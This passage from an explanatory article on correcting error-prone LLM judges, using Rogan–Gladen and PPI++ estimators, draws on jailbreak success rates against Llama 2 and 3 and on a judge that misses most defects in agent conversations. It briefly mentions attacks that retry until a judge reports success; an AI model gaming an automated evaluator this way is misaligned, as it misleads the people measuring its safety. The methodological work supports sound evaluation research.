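| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 52% | 10% ± 47 points |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 51% | 10% ± 94 points |

The last assessor barely distinguishes successes from failures, so we learn almost nothing about the true rate by correcting the count. If *r* equals *f*, the reported rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

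Correction can make an estimate worse. The first assessor's two errors cancel out when a third of the attempts work, so the reported rate is already right on average and correcting it only adds noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis from veterinary epidemiology showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

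Choosing a good mix of labeled failures and successes reduces the uncertainty. When real successes are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, so labeled failures are more useful than labeled successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first and using the results to choose the best mix. For the first assessor, 173 failures and 27 successes would reduce the margin from 5.2 points to 4.5.

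*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. In a test on 164 labeled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and misclassified 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers used these results to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs, so the correction depended on a small number of labels.

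Three errors in 94 put *f* at 3.2%, but the true value could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. If the model called 10% of a large set of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8%, but uncertainty in *f* alone would give a range from about 1% to 10%. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied values of *r* and *f*. They also resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

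### Combining many automated verdicts with a few human ones

Ignoring a judge can be better than correcting its count. If people labeled a random 200 of the 1,000 attempts and used only those labels, their estimate of a true rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points. That is slightly smaller than the margin for the first assessor's corrected figure, which also relied on 200 labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction saves work mainly when people can reuse the same *r* and *f* for many tests.

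Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a judge's verdicts on all attempts with people's verdicts on a random sample. Suppose a judge marks 135 of 1,000 attempts (13.5%) as successes. People label a random 200 of the 1,000 attempts and find 22 successes (11%), where the judge had marked 30 (15%). The judge's rate was 4 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting 4 points from its overall rate gives an estimate of 9.5%.

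The same calculation can start from the human labels. The judge's rate was 1.5 points higher in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more successes than usual. Lowering the human rate of 11% by 1.5 points also gives 9.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the human rate by only part of this difference:

estimate = human rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in sample)

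The weight *λ* depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human ones. Its best value is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*) / [*R*(1 − *R*)], according to Fiedler. For a judge with a recall *r* of 0.9 and a false-success rate *f* of 0.05, *λ* is 0.66 when the true rate *p* is 10%. The estimate is then 11% − 0.66 × 1.5 percentage points, or 10.0%.

The margin falls from 4.2 points with the human labels alone to about 3.1, as if people had labeled 360 attempts instead of 200. Grading more attempts automatically would help only a little, since the margin could not fall below about 2.8 points without more human labels. If the judge is nearly useless, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes extremely uncertain in that case.

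Researchers disagree about which of the two methods suits LLM judges better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two and, as Fiedler reports, finds that PPI++ uses the data better when verdicts are yes or no. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labeled set has a different share of successes from the set under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ, so it normally needs new human labels for each model. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to reuse labels from another model requires *λ* to be 1 / (*r* − *f*), which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

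### When the correction fails

Reusing a judge's error rates across models is risky because the rates may differ from model to model. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. All six of its false successes were against Llama 2. The last row below shows both models' rates corrected with the classifier's combined recall (56%) and false-success rate (0.6%).

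| Attack success rate | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, uncorrected | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Classifier, corrected with shared error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |

The correction gives the right total for the two models together but widens the false gap between them from 2.5 percentage points to 4.5.

Fiedler found the same problem when LLM judges graded exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true difference in accuracy. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

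| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, *r* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen when it was better. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of this bias, but the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

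Fiedler recommends measuring *r* − *f* for each model before sharing error rates between them. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning, but a small one does not guarantee that sharing is safe. In math, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a confident but wrong result.

The judge's error rates can also vary between attacks. For example, error rates measured on single attempts would not correct the score of an attack that keeps trying until the judge reports a success.

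The formula can't correct for missed defects when the judge reports none, because with *R* at zero the corrected rate is zero or negative for any judge that is better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked AI agents' conversations for defects and found only about a fifth of them. In one batch the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. A judge with an independent 20% chance of catching each defect would miss all 23 only 0.6% of the time. This judge's recall was therefore probably lower in that batch, or the defects were so alike that it missed them for the same reason.

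For batches in which the judge did report defects, the paper suggests that the true number was three to six times the number reported, but calls this only an order-of-magnitude illustration. Nobody had measured the judge's false-alarm rate, which greatly affects the estimate when reports are rare. If the judge flags 1% of an agent's messages and has a recall of 0.2, the corrected rate is 5% if there are no false alarms, but zero if the false-alarm rate is 1%. The paper also measured recall on types of defect, while the reported rate counted individual turns in the conversation.

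All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the sample mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures, a true success rate of 10% will appear as 14%, even after a perfect correction of the judge. More labels from the same people would narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. If the people and the judge both count fluent but useless instructions as successes, the check will make the judge look accurate. Having several people label the same cases can reveal disagreement, but specialists or practical tests may be needed to expose a mistake they all make.

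A change in the definition of success makes the old error rates invalid. If people labeled a reply as successful whenever the model did not refuse, correcting the judge's count gives the rate of non-refusals, not the rate of useful harmful answers, however careful the labeling. The researchers could reuse the same replies, but they would have to relabel them under the new definition and measure *r* and *f* again. Wan and colleagues recommend that red-teaming studies state their criterion for harm, along with the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, which would let readers see when old error rates no longer apply.

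None of these corrections removes duplicates, such as the nine claims for the Victoria Station bomber, so someone still has to match the claims to each other before counting them.
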